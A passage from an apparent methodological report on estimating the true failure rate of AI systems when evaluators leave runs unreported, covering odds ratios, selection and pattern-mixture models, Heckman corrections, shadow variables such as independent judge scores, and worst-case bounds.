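The odds ratio θ is the probability ratio λ multiplied by a second ratio, the probability that a failed run goes unreported divided by the probability that a passed run does. At λ = 3 these probabilities are 72.3% and 16.8%, so the second ratio is 4.3. If an evaluator reports 99% of passes and 90% of failures, λ is only 1.1 but θ is 11. If they report very few runs of either kind, the second ratio is close to 1 and θ is almost equal to λ. *Distributional interaction*, a paper on the same two measures in epidemiology, describes how an odds ratio increasingly overstates the ratio of probabilities as the event becomes more common. In an evaluation, the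 event is a run being reported, which is usually common. An analyst who reads "θ = 3" as "passes are three times as likely to be reported" will therefore overestimate the true failure rate.

λ has the practical advantage that it works when nobody outside the company knows how many runs it started. With q = 2% and λ = 3, the true rate is 5.8% whether 200 runs are missing or 20,000. With θ = 13, the failure rate among the missing runs is about 21%, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 2%, if almost nothing is missing, to nearly 21%, if almost everything is. The analyst needs the reporting share π to combine the two groups:

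p = πq + (1 − π)r, where r/(1 − r) = θ · q/(1 − q)

λ is also unaffected by losses that have nothing to do with the outcome. In the crash example, θ is 8.1. If a server outage also destroys a random fifth of all the surviving runs, λ stays at 1.36 but θ drops to 2.5, because the missing runs now include many ordinary ones. This matters when the causes are mixed. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, study data in which some outcomes are missing for harmless reasons and others are not, and the analyst can't tell which are which. A value of θ borrowed from an evaluation with few outages could be badly wrong for one with many.

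θ has the advantage that every value from zero to infinity describes a possible set of runs. Higgins and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their odds ratio to Magder's earlier "response probability ratio", which compares the probabilities of observing patients with and without the event. Magder's ratio is λ if the event is a pass and 1/λ if it is a failure. In the running example, λ can't be 20. That value would give a true failure rate of 29%, or 290 failures in 1,000 runs, but 784 runs are known to have passed, so at most 216 can have failed.

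θ is also convenient when an evaluator publishes the reasons for missing runs, because each reason can have its own value. In the haloperidol analysis, Higgins and colleagues treated patients who left because the drug wasn't working as failures, and assumed that patients who were lost to follow-up did as well as the observed patients in their group. Suppose that an outage destroyed 120 of the 200 unreported runs, 50 timed out and the evaluator withheld 30 because they had failed. If θ is 1 for the outage and 10 for the timeouts, the unreported runs contain about 2.4, 8.5 and 30 failures respectively. The true failure rate is then 5.7%, which corresponds to a λ of just under 3 for the evaluation as a whole.

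### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

λ belongs naturally to a selection model, which joins the distribution of outcomes to the probability that each outcome is reported. Statisticians also use pattern-mixture models, which start from whether an outcome is missing. *A mean score method for sensitivity analysis* (2017) contrasts the two for clinical trials. A selection model relates a patient's chance of dropping out to the patient's response, while a pattern-mixture model describes how patients who drop out differ from those who finish.

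Franks, Airoldi and Rubin (2016), in *Non-standard conditionally specified models for non-ignorable missing data*, write the two models as two ways of factoring one joint distribution. For runs that pass or fail, the factorizations are:

- Selection model: Pr(outcome and reporting status) = Pr(outcome) × Pr(reporting status | outcome)
- Pattern-mixture model: Pr(outcome and reporting status) = Pr(reporting status) × Pr(outcome | reporting status)

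The table for λ = 3 shows that the selection model and the pattern-mixture model are equivalent, because the three numbers from either model are enough to fill in the whole table. In the selection model, which follows the rows, 5.8% of runs fail (p), and the evaluator reports 27.7% of failures (a) and 83.2% of passes (b). In the pattern-mixture model, which follows the columns, the evaluator reports 80% of runs (π), and failures make up 2% of reported runs (q) and 20.8% of unreported runs (r).

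In the pattern-mixture form, readers of the evaluation know π and q but have no data on r, the failure rate among unreported runs. Little's *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data* (1993) calls such models "chronically underidentified" for this reason. The selection form has the same gap, but this is harder to see because all three of its numbers are unknown and the published results constrain them only in combination.

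Franks and colleagues prefer a third form, which John Tukey suggested. It combines the distribution of the observed outcomes, which comes from the data, with the odds that each kind of outcome goes missing, which the analyst has to supply. In the example, the odds that a failed run goes unreported are 72.3/27.7, or 2.61, and multiplying by the 16 reported failures gives 41.7 unreported ones. The odds for a passed run are 0.202, and multiplying by the 784 reported passes gives 158.3 unreported ones.

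### Why more reported runs do not reveal λ

A statistician calls a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data, together with the assumptions made, fixes it uniquely. Neither p nor λ is identified here. Consider two evaluators who each start 1,000 runs:

- The first tests a system that fails 2% of the time, and reports 80% of failures and 80% of passes. λ is 1.
- The second tests a system that fails 10% of the time, and reports 16% of failures and 87.1% of passes. λ is 5.4.

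For the first evaluator, the chance that a given run ends up as a reported failure is 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%. For the second it is 0.10 × 0.16, also 1.6%. Both have a 78.4% chance of a reported pass and a 20% chance of no report. Any set of published results is therefore equally probable under either evaluator's system and reporting habits, so no statistical test of those results can tell the two cases apart.

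The same construction works for every value of p that the counts allow. Suppose that readers know q and π exactly. Reported failures make up πq of all runs started, and unreported runs make up 1 − π. Choose any p between πq, where all the unreported runs passed, and πq + (1 − π), where they all failed. Then set the reporting probabilities to

a = πq/p and b = π(1 − q)/(1 − p)

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so they are possible reporting probabilities. The share of runs that become reported failures is p × a = πq, and the share that become reported passes is (1 − p) × b = π(1 − q). These equal the observed shares whichever p was chosen. Each p has its own λ = b/a, so a range of pairs (p, λ) produces the same reports.

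Adding runs only makes the estimates of q and π more precise. If the evaluator started a million runs and reported 800,000, including 16,000 failures, readers would know q almost perfectly. They still couldn't tell a 2% failure rate with λ = 1 from a 10% failure rate with λ = 5.4. Dividing the runs by task or length doesn't help either, because each group has its own unknown λ.

*Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (Franks, D'Amour and Feller, 2019) gives a general version of this result that also covers outcomes measured on a scale. It reweights the distribution of the observed outcomes to obtain that of the missing ones, using weights that depend on a sensitivity parameter. This parameter does not appear in the model for the observed outcomes, so every value of it fits the data equally well and it cannot be estimated from the data. The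 analyst can therefore fit the observed data once and then try as many values of the parameter as they like. With pass or fail outcomes, this means estimating q once and multiplying its odds by different values of λ.

Methods that recover a single answer have to add an assumption. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) uses the term "self-masking" for a variable that directly causes its own missingness, as when an evaluator withholds a run because it failed. One recovery result it discusses assumes no self-masking. Suen and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Multivariate Missingness with Tree Graphs and Conjugate Odds*, note that selection models and pattern-mixture models both require untestable assumptions for identification. Their method borrows information from units with more variables observed. If the only variable is each run's outcome,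 their assumption reduces to θ = 1, which is complete-case analysis.

Analysts can instead give the unknown IMOR a probability distribution, but the data do little to narrow it. White and Higgins try this with the haloperidol trials, using a distribution that puts 95% of the probability on IMORs between about 1/50 and 50. For the Beasley trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of improvement rates widens from 0.73–1.50 to 0.51–2.32, and the trial's weight in the combined result falls from 31% to 11%. If the same share of outcomes were missing, recruiting more patients would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to the IMOR.

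Publishing the number of runs started does rule out some values of λ. The largest possible value occurs when every unreported run failed. The evaluator has then reported all the passes, so b = 1, and reported a share πq of runs as failures out of a true total of πq + (1 − π). Dividing b by a gives

maximum λ = 1 + (1 − π)/(πq)

In the example, the maximum λ is 1 + 0.2/(0.8 × 0.02) = 13.5, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 21.6%, the top of the worst-case bounds. If the evaluator had reported 99% of the runs instead of 80%, λ could be at most 1.5, and the true failure rate at most 3%. If the number of runs started is unknown, λ has no maximum, because the evaluator could have left any number of failed runs unreported.

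### When no failures are reported

The formula multiplies the reported odds of failure by λ, so with no reported failures it gives zero for any finite λ. If an evaluator reports 800 passes and no failures, the estimated failure rate is 0% whether λ is 1 or 100. This estimate is a poor guide to the 200 unreported runs, since even a fairly unsafe system might produce no reported failures if the evaluator rarely reports them.

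A better approach is to apply λ to the highest value of q that is reasonably compatible with the data. If q were 0.37%, the chance of seeing no failures in 800 independent reported runs would be 5%, so 0.37% is the 95% upper limit on q. That is equivalent to odds of about 0.00375. Multiplying by λ = 5 gives odds of 0.0188, or a failure rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would contain about 18 failures. The evaluator would report three of them on average, and would report none about one time in 20.

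Adding a small number to both counts gives a much lower figure. Higgins and colleagues add one half to the counts of successes and failures in trials where either is zero, so that they can calculate ratios. Doing the same here gives reported odds of 0.5/800.5 and, with λ = 5, a failure rate of 0.3%. But that estimate is nearly proportional to the number added, so adding one instead would roughly double it. The upper limit of 1.8% is more useful for a safety claim because it shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be if λ is 5.

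Neither calculation works if the evaluator never reports failures. λ is then infinite, and the 800 passes would look the same whether the system had failed none or all of the 200 unreported runs. Franks, Airoldi and Rubin exclude this case from their method, which requires every possible outcome to have some chance of being observed. The start count can't cap λ either, because the formula for λ's maximum divides by q, which is zero. Before multiplying by λ, an analyst needs some reason to believe that the evaluator would sometimes have reported a failure.

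### When λ differs between tasks

A single λ for a whole evaluation can mislead if reporting differs from task to task. Suppose an evaluator runs a system 500 times on a short task and 500 times on a long one. They report every pass on both tasks and every failure on the short task, but only one in five failures on the long task, so λ is 1 for the short task and 5 for the long one. The table shows the results for two systems that each fail 110 of their 1,000 runs.

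| | Failures on the short task | Failures on the long task | Reported failures | q | p | λ for all runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 3.3% | 11% | 3.7 |
| System 2 | 100 | 10 | 102 | 10.3% | 11% | 1.1 |

The evaluator treats both systems identically, but the overall λ is 3.7 for the first and 1.1 for the second because it depends on how each system's failures are split between the two tasks. If an analyst applies the first system's λ to the second, the estimated failure rate is 30%, almost three times the true rate. Averaging the two tasks' values of λ doesn't work either. The average is 3, which gives estimates of 9.2% for the first system and 25.6% for the second.

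The overall λ can differ from 1 even when λ is 1 within every task. In the earlier time-limit example, passes and failures of the same length were equally likely to survive. But most failures were on long tasks, which timed out more often. Across all runs, 68% of passes survived but only 52.5% of failures did, so λ was 1.3.

The remedy is to correct each task separately and then average the results, weighting by runs started as in the time-limit example. For the first system, the short task has 10 reported failures and 490 reported passes, so λ = 1 gives a failure rate of 2%. The long task has 20 reported failures and 400 reported passes, so λ = 5 gives 20%. With 500 runs started on each task, the average is the correct 11%. Using a separate λ for each task therefore requires knowing how many runs were started on each, or at least their proportions, while using a single λ does not.

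An analyst also cannot avoid the problem by assuming that θ is constant whenever λ is. Suppose λ is 3 on two tasks. If the evaluator reports 30% of passes and 10% of failures on the first task, θ is 3.9. If they report 90% of passes and 30% of failures on the second, θ is 21.

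## Selection models that give a single estimate, and what they assume

Many combinations of failure rate and reporting ratio fit the same published results, but analysts often need a single estimate. To get one, they make an assumption about how outcomes are distributed or use additional information about the missing cases. Economists use such models for wages, medical statisticians for patients who leave trials, and meta-analysts for unpublished studies. All of these models could be adapted to evaluation runs.

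### The Heckman model

Economists can observe a woman's wage only if she works, and women who would earn little may be less likely to take a job. James Heckman's model, developed in the 1970s, corrects for this by describing the wage and the decision to work together. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, explain the method, and the same steps apply to evaluation runs. Suppose that a benchmark gives each run a score out of 100. The model has two equations:

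- Outcome equation: score = Xβ + e
- Reporting equation: the evaluator reports the run if Zα + v is above zero

X stands for known features of the run that may affect its score, such as task length, and Z for known features that may affect whether the evaluator reports it. The coefficients β and α measure the size of these effects. The errors e and v cover everything else, such as luck during the run or a lost connection afterwards. The model assumes that both errors are normally distributed and allows them to be correlated. If the correlation ρ is positive, runs that went better than expected are more likely to be reported.

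A positive correlation makes the reported scores too high on average, by an amount that the model can calculate:

average reported score = Xβ + ρσ · M(Zα)

Here σ is the standard deviation of e, and v is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. M is the correction term, called the inverse Mills ratio. It equals the height of the normal curve at Zα divided by the area to the left of Zα, and this area is the probability that the evaluator reports the run. M is about 0.11 for a run with a 95% chance of being reported, 0.35 at 80% and 0.80 at 50%.

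The analyst then works in three steps:

1. Use all the runs started, reported or not, to estimate how Z affects the chance of being reported.
2. Calculate M for each reported run.
3. Regress the reported scores on X and M. The coefficient on M estimates ρσ, and Xβ gives the average score with the selection removed.

For example, suppose that an evaluator reports 95% of the runs made when its servers are quiet, with an average score of 61.1, and 50% of those made when they are busy, with an average of 68.0. Suppose also that server load doesn't affect how well the system does. The reported averages differ by 6.9 points and the values of M by 0.69, so ρσ is 10. Subtracting ρσM, which is 10 × 0.11 for the quiet hours, from the quiet-hours average gives a true average of 60.

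The reporting shares and the two averages in this calculation come from data, but the values of M come from the assumed normal curve. Winship and Mare mention an alternative by Olsen that assumes uniformly distributed errors, which makes the correction proportional to the share of runs missing. Under that assumption, the same data give a true average of 60.3. The two answers are close because nearly all runs from the quiet hours were reported, so neither method has to extrapolate far. If the evaluator had reported only 60% and 20% of the runs, with averages of 66.4 and 74.0, the estimate would be 60.0 assuming normal errors and 58.9 assuming uniform errors.

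The model depends much more on the normal curve when the same variables appear in both equations. M is then a function of variables already in the regression, and the analyst can separate its effect from theirs only because M is curved. M curves only slightly over the usual range. As the chance of being reported rises from 60% to 90%, M falls from 0.64 to 0.19. Halfway between those two points on the Zα scale, M is 0.38, while a straight line would give 0.42. If ρσ is 10, the evidence for selection is a bend of about 0.4 points in the average score. Winship and Mare note that researchers can seldom justify the exact form of M on substantive grounds, so the method usually needs at least one variable in Z that is not in X.

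The shape assumption can also make the estimate worse. Winship and Mare describe work by Goldberger on estimating an average when values beyond a cutoff are missing. Wrongly assuming normal errors substantially biased the estimate even when the true distribution was close to normal, and the corrected estimate could be worse than the plain average of the observed values. Other researchers found that this bias was minimal in samples that were 75% complete and substantial in almost all samples that were less than half complete. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, surveyed simulation studies and concluded that when M is nearly a straight-line function of the other variables, ordinary regression on the observed cases, with no correction, is the most robust of the simple methods.

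### The pass/fail version

When each run either passes or fails, the outcome equation describes a hidden tendency to fail, and a run fails if this tendency crosses a threshold. The reporting equation stays the same. If the error terms in the two equations are jointly normal, this is a bivariate probit model with selection.

In the running example, the evaluator started 1,000 runs and reported 800, of which 16 were failures. The table shows the true failure rate for several correlations between a run's tendency to fail and its tendency to be reported.

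| Correlation | True failure rate, p | Reporting ratio, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4.0% | 2.1 |
| −0.8 | 8.7% | 4.7 |
| −1 | 21.6% | 13.5 |

Every row fits the published results exactly because the model has three unknowns (the two thresholds and the correlation), while the results provide only two numbers, the reporting share and the reported failure rate. Assuming normal errors replaces the unknown λ with an unknown correlation that is no easier to estimate.

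Splitting the runs into short and long tasks doesn't help if task length can affect both equations. Each group has its own two thresholds and the groups share one correlation, so there are five unknowns but only four published numbers. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) gives a general proof that a closely related model is not identified when one two-valued variable appears in both equations and no variable appears in only one, even if the errors really are normal. Software may still print an estimate, since an optimisation routine can stop at one of many equally good solutions.

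### Diggle and Kenward's dropout model

Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop-out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, built a selection model for studies that measure the same subjects repeatedly. The measurements follow a joint normal distribution, and the chance of dropping out depends on the last recorded measurement and on the one that would have come next:

log-odds of dropping out = c0 + c1 × previous measurement + c2 × current measurement

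If c2 is zero, dropout depends only on recorded values and the data are missing at random (MAR); otherwise, they are missing not at random (MNAR). The current measurement is missing for a subject who has just dropped out, so the method averages over the values it could have taken under the normal distribution.

This makes it possible to estimate c2, but the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape. Suppose the recorded measurements contain fewer low values than a normal curve would. If the full set of measurements is normal, subjects with low values must have dropped out, but if it was lopsided to begin with, the same records are consistent with harmless dropout.

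Kenward showed in 1998 how much the result can depend on the assumed error distribution. He returned to an example from the 1994 paper, the milk yields of 107 dairy cows over two years. In the second year 27 of the cows had mastitis, an udder infection, and the analysis treated their yields that year as missing. With normal errors, infection seemed to depend on the yield the cow would have had. When Kenward used a distribution with heavier tails, the evidence for this largely disappeared. It had come from two cows with unusual recorded yields, and without them there was no need to assume MNAR dropout.

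An evaluator could apply such a model to an agent's scores at successive checkpoints in a run. The model can't be used if each run has only a single pass/fail verdict, because pass/fail results have no lower tail from which values could be missing.

### Why a good fit is not evidence

Molenberghs and colleagues generalised the problem in 2008 in *Every Missingness Not at Random Model Has a Missingness at Random Counterpart with Equal Fit*. They start with a fitted MNAR model, keep everything it implies about the observed data, and change only how it fills in the missing values.

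For a single pass/fail outcome, the missing-at-random (MAR) counterpart of a selection model is complete-case analysis. In the running example, a selection model with λ = 3 gives a true failure rate of 5.8% and its MAR counterpart gives 2%, but both fit the published results exactly.

Goodness of fit therefore can't validate a selection model. A model could reproduce a company's published runs perfectly and still give a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of three. An MNAR model sometimes fits better than a particular MAR model, as with the milk yields, but that comparison tests the MAR assumption and the assumption of a normal distribution together. A different MAR model, with a non-normal distribution, would fit just as well.

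Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, examine when the 2008 construction yields an MAR model. That construction fills each gap using the original model's distribution for all cases, reported or not. In the example, it gives the 200 unreported runs a failure rate of 5.8%, or 11.5 failures. Adding the 16 reported failures makes the overall rate 2.8%. The unreported runs still fail more often than the reported ones, so the result is not MAR. An MAR model that fits equally well exists, but it must have an overall failure rate of 2%. Morikawa and colleagues credit Gill, Robins and others with proving earlier that such a model always exists when outcomes take a limited number of values.

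They call missingness "completion-invariant" if filling the gaps in this way leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Standard MAR methods then give correct overall rates, with the usual standard errors, even if the data are MNAR. This can happen when selective losses cancel out. Suppose each run includes three independent checks, each passed half the time. The evaluator publishes all three results for a third of the runs and withholds either the third result or the last two for the rest. If a run passed the third check, the evaluator withholds only that result with probability 1/2 and the last two with probability 1/6. If the run failed it, these probabilities are reversed. The pass rate on the third check is then 75% where only that result is missing and 25% where two are missing, but 50% across all runs missing that result, the same as where it is published.

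Researchers can test for completion-invariance by filling the gaps from a fitted model and comparing the completed data with that model. If they don't match, the model and the condition can't both be right, but the test doesn't identify which is wrong. Completion-invariance doesn't help when each run has a single verdict, because the data can then be incomplete in only one way, which makes the condition the same as missing at random (MAR).

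### Which assumptions the data can test

Some assumptions about missing data have testable consequences. Mohan and Pearl show that data can contradict some MAR and MNAR models when several variables have missing values. They disagree with the methodologist Paul Allison, whom they quote as saying that there is "no empirical way to discriminate one nonignorable model from another", where "nonignorable" roughly means MNAR.

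Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, illustrate this with medical records in which smoking status and bronchitis diagnosis may each be missing. In one model, smoking status is missing at random, and the chance that a diagnosis is missing depends only on what the record shows about smoking. If both variables are yes or no, the model has seven free parameters and the records supply eight independent numbers, so the model imposes one restriction that the records can violate. If gaps in smoking status can depend on whether the patient has bronchitis, the model has eight parameters and can fit any records.

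MAR can't be tested with a single pass/fail outcome, because the published results supply only two numbers within each group of runs and fitting MAR uses both. An evaluation that gives each run two verdicts, such as whether the agent finished its task and whether it acted safely, might allow a test of whether safety verdicts go missing more often when the agent fails the task. But Nabi and Bhattacharya note that the assumption that no variable affects its own missingness is untestable in many cases, and an evaluator who withholds a safety verdict because it was a failure violates that assumption.

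Identifying the true failure rate therefore requires information beyond the published verdicts. Statisticians have studied three main sources: a variable that affects only reporting, records of repeated attempts to get an outcome, and a variable related to reporting only through the outcome.

### A variable that affects only reporting

An exclusion restriction requires a variable that changes the chance that a run is reported but, given X, is unrelated to the run's outcome. In the Heckman example, this variable was server load. If p is the same in quiet and busy hours, any difference between their reported failure rates must come from reporting.

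An excluded variable such as server load is not always enough to give a single answer. With two levels of load there are four published numbers but five unknowns: p and the chances of reporting a pass and a failure at each level. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) explains that the standard exclusion restriction does not by itself identify the answer, and adds the condition that the link between the outcome and selection does not vary with the excluded variable. In the pass/fail model with normal errors, this means the correlation is the same at both levels of load, which reduces the unknowns to four. Other economists do not use an excluded variable. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024), for example, leaves the shape of the errors free but restricts the form of the selection equation, so the analyst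 has to defend that restriction instead.

An excluded variable is most useful if reporting is almost complete at one of its levels. Suppose that the 1,000 runs in the running example divide as follows:

| | Started | Reported | Reported failures | Possible range for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 500 | 495 | 12 | 2.4% to 3.4% |
| Busy hours | 500 | 305 | 4 | 0.8% to 39.8% |

If load doesn't affect outcomes, the quiet-hours range applies to all the runs, so the evaluation had between 24 and 34 failures, apart from chance variation. This range doesn't require assuming normally distributed errors.

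The condition most open to doubt is that server load doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. An agent with a time limit gets less done on a slow server, and when Buchanan and colleagues gave agents more time on Terminal-Bench, many more of them passed. Load could therefore cause failures as well as missing runs. The condition is more plausible if the limit counts steps instead of minutes, or if load affects only what happens after the agent has finished, such as uploading the log. The evaluator must also not have scheduled harder tasks for particular hours.

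Release deadlines are a worse candidate. Runs that finish close to a deadline are more likely to be left out, but they may also use a later version of the model or cover tasks that the team had put off. The company may also move the deadline because of the results. Fixing the deadline in advance and doing the runs in random order would avoid these problems, but the deadline would still mainly explain why late runs are missing. It would provide little information about how the company treated failures it had time to report.

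Researchers can also create an excluded variable. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that credible ones are hard to find, and cites a study by DiNardo and colleagues that randomly assigned participants in a housing experiment to different intensities of follow-up. An evaluator could likewise pick runs at random for extra effort to recover lost outcomes. The extra effort would then be unrelated to the outcome, provided it starts only after the agent has finished.

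### Records of repeated attempts

Survey organisations often record how many times they called each person before getting a response. If people who answer the second call differ from those who answer the first, the difference gives some indication of what people who never answer are like. A simple method uses late responders to represent people who never respond.

*A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (Miao, Li and Sun, 2021) shows that the records alone don't identify the true rate of a yes/no outcome, because two calls supply only four numbers for five unknowns. To identify it, the paper assumes "stableness of resistance", meaning that the odds ratio linking the outcome to responding is the same at the first call and, among those who did not respond, at the second. For evaluations, this means θ must be the same at both attempts. At each attempt,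 both outcomes must also have some chance of being reported and some chance of going unreported.

The assumption cannot be tested. Miao and colleagues consider it plausible if the reason for not responding, such as social stigma, stays the same between calls. In *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) warn that it may fail in an election survey if interest in politics changes between contacts.

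Most retry logs from AI evaluations can't be used like a survey's call records because they don't meet a more basic requirement, that every attempt be an attempt to observe the same outcome. A second call to a person seeks the same answer as the first, but a second run of an AI system on the same task produces a new outcome, which may be a pass even if the first was a failure. Logs of repeated attempts to grade one finished run do meet the requirement, as do records of repeated requests to a company for the same withheld result.

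Even a suitable log can give very unstable estimates when failures are rare. Suppose that the first attempt at grading 1,000 finished runs yields 685 verdicts, of which 672 are passes, and a second attempt yields another 115, of which 112 are passes. The table keeps the passes fixed and moves one failure at a time from the first attempt to the second, so each move lowers the first attempt's verdict count by one and raises the second's by one.

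| Failures at first attempt | Failures at second attempt | Estimated failures among the 200 ungraded runs | p | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| 13 | 3 | 18 | 3.4% | 3.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 97 | 11.3% | 26 |

A single failure found at the second attempt instead of the first raises the estimate from 3.4% to 11.3%. Using the second-attempt runs to represent the ungraded ones would be much more stable, giving 2.1% in the middle row, but it assumes that the ungraded runs are no worse than the second-attempt runs.

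Stableness of resistance is also doubtful for grading. The first attempt to grade a run may fail because the grading software was overloaded, which is unrelated to the outcome, and the second may fail because the agent's behaviour was hard to judge. θ would then be 1 at the first attempt and higher at the second.

### A variable related to reporting only through the outcome

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, study what they call a shadow variable. It must be available for every case and meet two conditions:

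- It is associated with the outcome, given X.
- Once the outcome and X are known, it is unrelated to whether the outcome is observed.

One example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some children had no assessment from a teacher, possibly because of what the teacher would have reported, but every child had one from a parent. The parent's view probably matches the teacher's fairly often, and among children whom teachers view the same way, it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. If both assessments are yes or no, there are five unknowns and five independent equations, and these two conditions guarantee a single solution.

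Task difficulty might seem to qualify, because harder tasks produce more failures. If an evaluator reports a fraction a of failures and a fraction b of passes at every level of difficulty, then at each level:

reported failures / a + reported passes / b = runs started

Two levels of difficulty give two equations, enough to solve for a and b. But the second condition usually doesn't hold, because hard tasks take longer and have more time to crash. Suppose an evaluator starts 500 easy runs and 500 hard ones, and the system fails 10 of the easy runs and 100 of the hard ones. Crashes remove 10% of the easy runs and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of outcome. The evaluator reports 9 failures and 441 passes on the easy tasks, and 80 failures and 320 passes on the hard ones. Solving the equations gives a = 54%, b = 91% and a failure rate of 16.6%, when the true rate is 11%. All three values are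 possible, so the evaluator can't detect the mistake from the results. Adjusting for difficulty under MAR would have given the correct rate.

In bad cases, the equations reveal a problem by giving an impossible result. In the earlier example, where an evaluator reported every failure on short tasks but only one in five on long tasks, the equations imply that the evaluator reported 116% of the first system's passes.

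A randomly assigned test condition is a somewhat better candidate. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses assignment to HIV treatment in a similar way. It assumes that surviving patients with the same outcome are equally likely to have it recorded, whichever treatment they are on. An evaluator could randomly assign some runs to a version of the test that gives the AI system a stronger incentive to act unsafely. Randomisation makes the two groups of runs comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that both versions of the test crash equally often or that a company is equally willing to publish failures from each.

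Of these candidates, scores from an independent evaluator come closest to meeting their condition. They don't have to be very accurate, because a shadow variable can be a mismeasured version of the outcome itself (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015, *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*).

Suppose an outside evaluator uses an automated judge to read the logs of all 1,000 runs in the running example. The judge flags 12 of the 16 reported failures (75%) and 49 of the 784 reported passes (6.25%). It also flags 29 of the 200 unreported runs. If all 200 had passed, it would have flagged about 12.5. The difference between the two rates is 0.6875, so each failure among the unreported runs adds that many flags on average, and the 16.5 extra flags imply 24 failures. Adding the 16 reported failures gives 40 failures in 1,000 runs, a true failure rate of 4%.

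The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on reported and unreported runs, though it doesn't require normal errors or an assumed λ. If the company sees the flags and uses them to decide what to publish, the flags affect reporting directly and the second condition fails, so the company shouldn't see the score until it has published. Differences in severity are harder to deal with. A company might withhold its most blatant failures, which a judge would also find easiest to spot. If the judge catches 95% of the withheld failures instead of 75%, the 29 flags imply only about 19 failures. If the withheld failures are subtle and the judge catches 50%, the flags imply 38.

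The estimate is also less precise when failures are rare. With only 16 reported failures, the 95% interval for the judge's detection rate runs from 48% to 93%. That uncertainty alone means the unreported runs could contain between 19 and 40 failures.

Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng note that a two-valued shadow variable, such as a simple flag, does not identify an outcome with three values (pass, partial pass and fail, for example) without further restrictions. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, keep the second condition but do not require the variable to be informative enough for a single estimate, so their method gives a range. They had language models assess customer-service conversations, including those with no customer rating. Once the actual rating was known, the assessments added little or nothing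 to predictions of whether a customer left a rating, which supports the condition in that setting. Using the assessments made the ranges for the average rating about 89% narrower.

An outside evaluator could do the same with the logs of unreported runs, but only if the company keeps those logs and hands over all of them. If the company can choose which logs to share, the independent scores will have gaps too, and those gaps may also depend on how the runs ended.

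## Bounding the failure rate instead of assuming the odds

An analyst who has no independent scores and can't defend a particular value of λ can still calculate the lowest and highest values the true failure rate could take. Each assumption the analyst adds can narrow this range, and readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on that assumption.

### Worst-case bounds

In the earlier formula p = πq + (1 − π)r, readers who know how many runs the evaluator started lack only r, the failure rate among the unreported runs. Setting r to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds:

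πq ≤ p ≤ πq + (1 − π)

In the running example, the evaluator started 1,000 runs and reported 800, of which 16 were failures. If the other 200 all passed, the failure rate is 1.6% (16 of 1,000). If they all failed, it is 21.6% (216 of 1,000). The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. They require no assumption about why the runs are missing. Without such an assumption, the bounds can't be narrower, because any number of failures from 16 to 216 is possible.

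The distance between the bounds is 1 − π, the share of runs missing. Here it is 20 percentage points, and it would be the same for 100 runs or a million if a fifth of them went unreported. It also doesn't depend on q, the failure rate among reported runs. If the evaluator had reported 800 passes and no failures, p could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If readers don't know how many runs the evaluator started, π could be close to zero, and the 800 published results are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

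Comparisons between systems are even less certain, because the widths of the two ranges add up. Suppose a second system has a reported failure rate of 4%, also with 800 of 1,000 runs reported. Its true rate is between 3.2% and 23.2%, so it could be anywhere from 18.4 points lower to 21.6 points higher than the first system's.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The table shows the range for the running example under several assumptions.

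| Assumption | Range for p |
|---|---|
| None, with an unknown number of runs started | 0% to 100% |
| None, with 1,000 runs started | 1.6% to 21.6% |
| The evaluator reports failures no more often than passes (λ is at least 1) | 2.0% to 21.6% |
| A quarter of the missing runs are missing for reasons related to their outcome | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| λ is between 1 and 3 | 2.0% to 5.8% |
| Every run had at least a 50% chance of being reported | 1.6% to 3.2% |

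Assuming that λ is at least 1 raises only the lower bound, from 1.6% to 2.0%. Many readers would accept this assumption for a company's test of its own product, but it can be wrong in a dangerous-capability test, where a failure is a successful attack. The runs that stall or time out there are mostly ones in which the attack was going badly. They would have been passes, so λ is below 1 and the true failure rate is lower than the reported one.

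Assuming that λ is at most 3 lowers the upper bound to 5.8%, the rate calculated earlier for λ = 3. This narrows the range a great deal, but the analyst must defend the choice of 3, and nothing in the published results supports it over 2 or 10. An analyst who doesn't want to assume whether λ is above or below 1 can let it vary between 1/3 and 3. The lower bound then returns to 1.6%, because the start count rules out anything lower.

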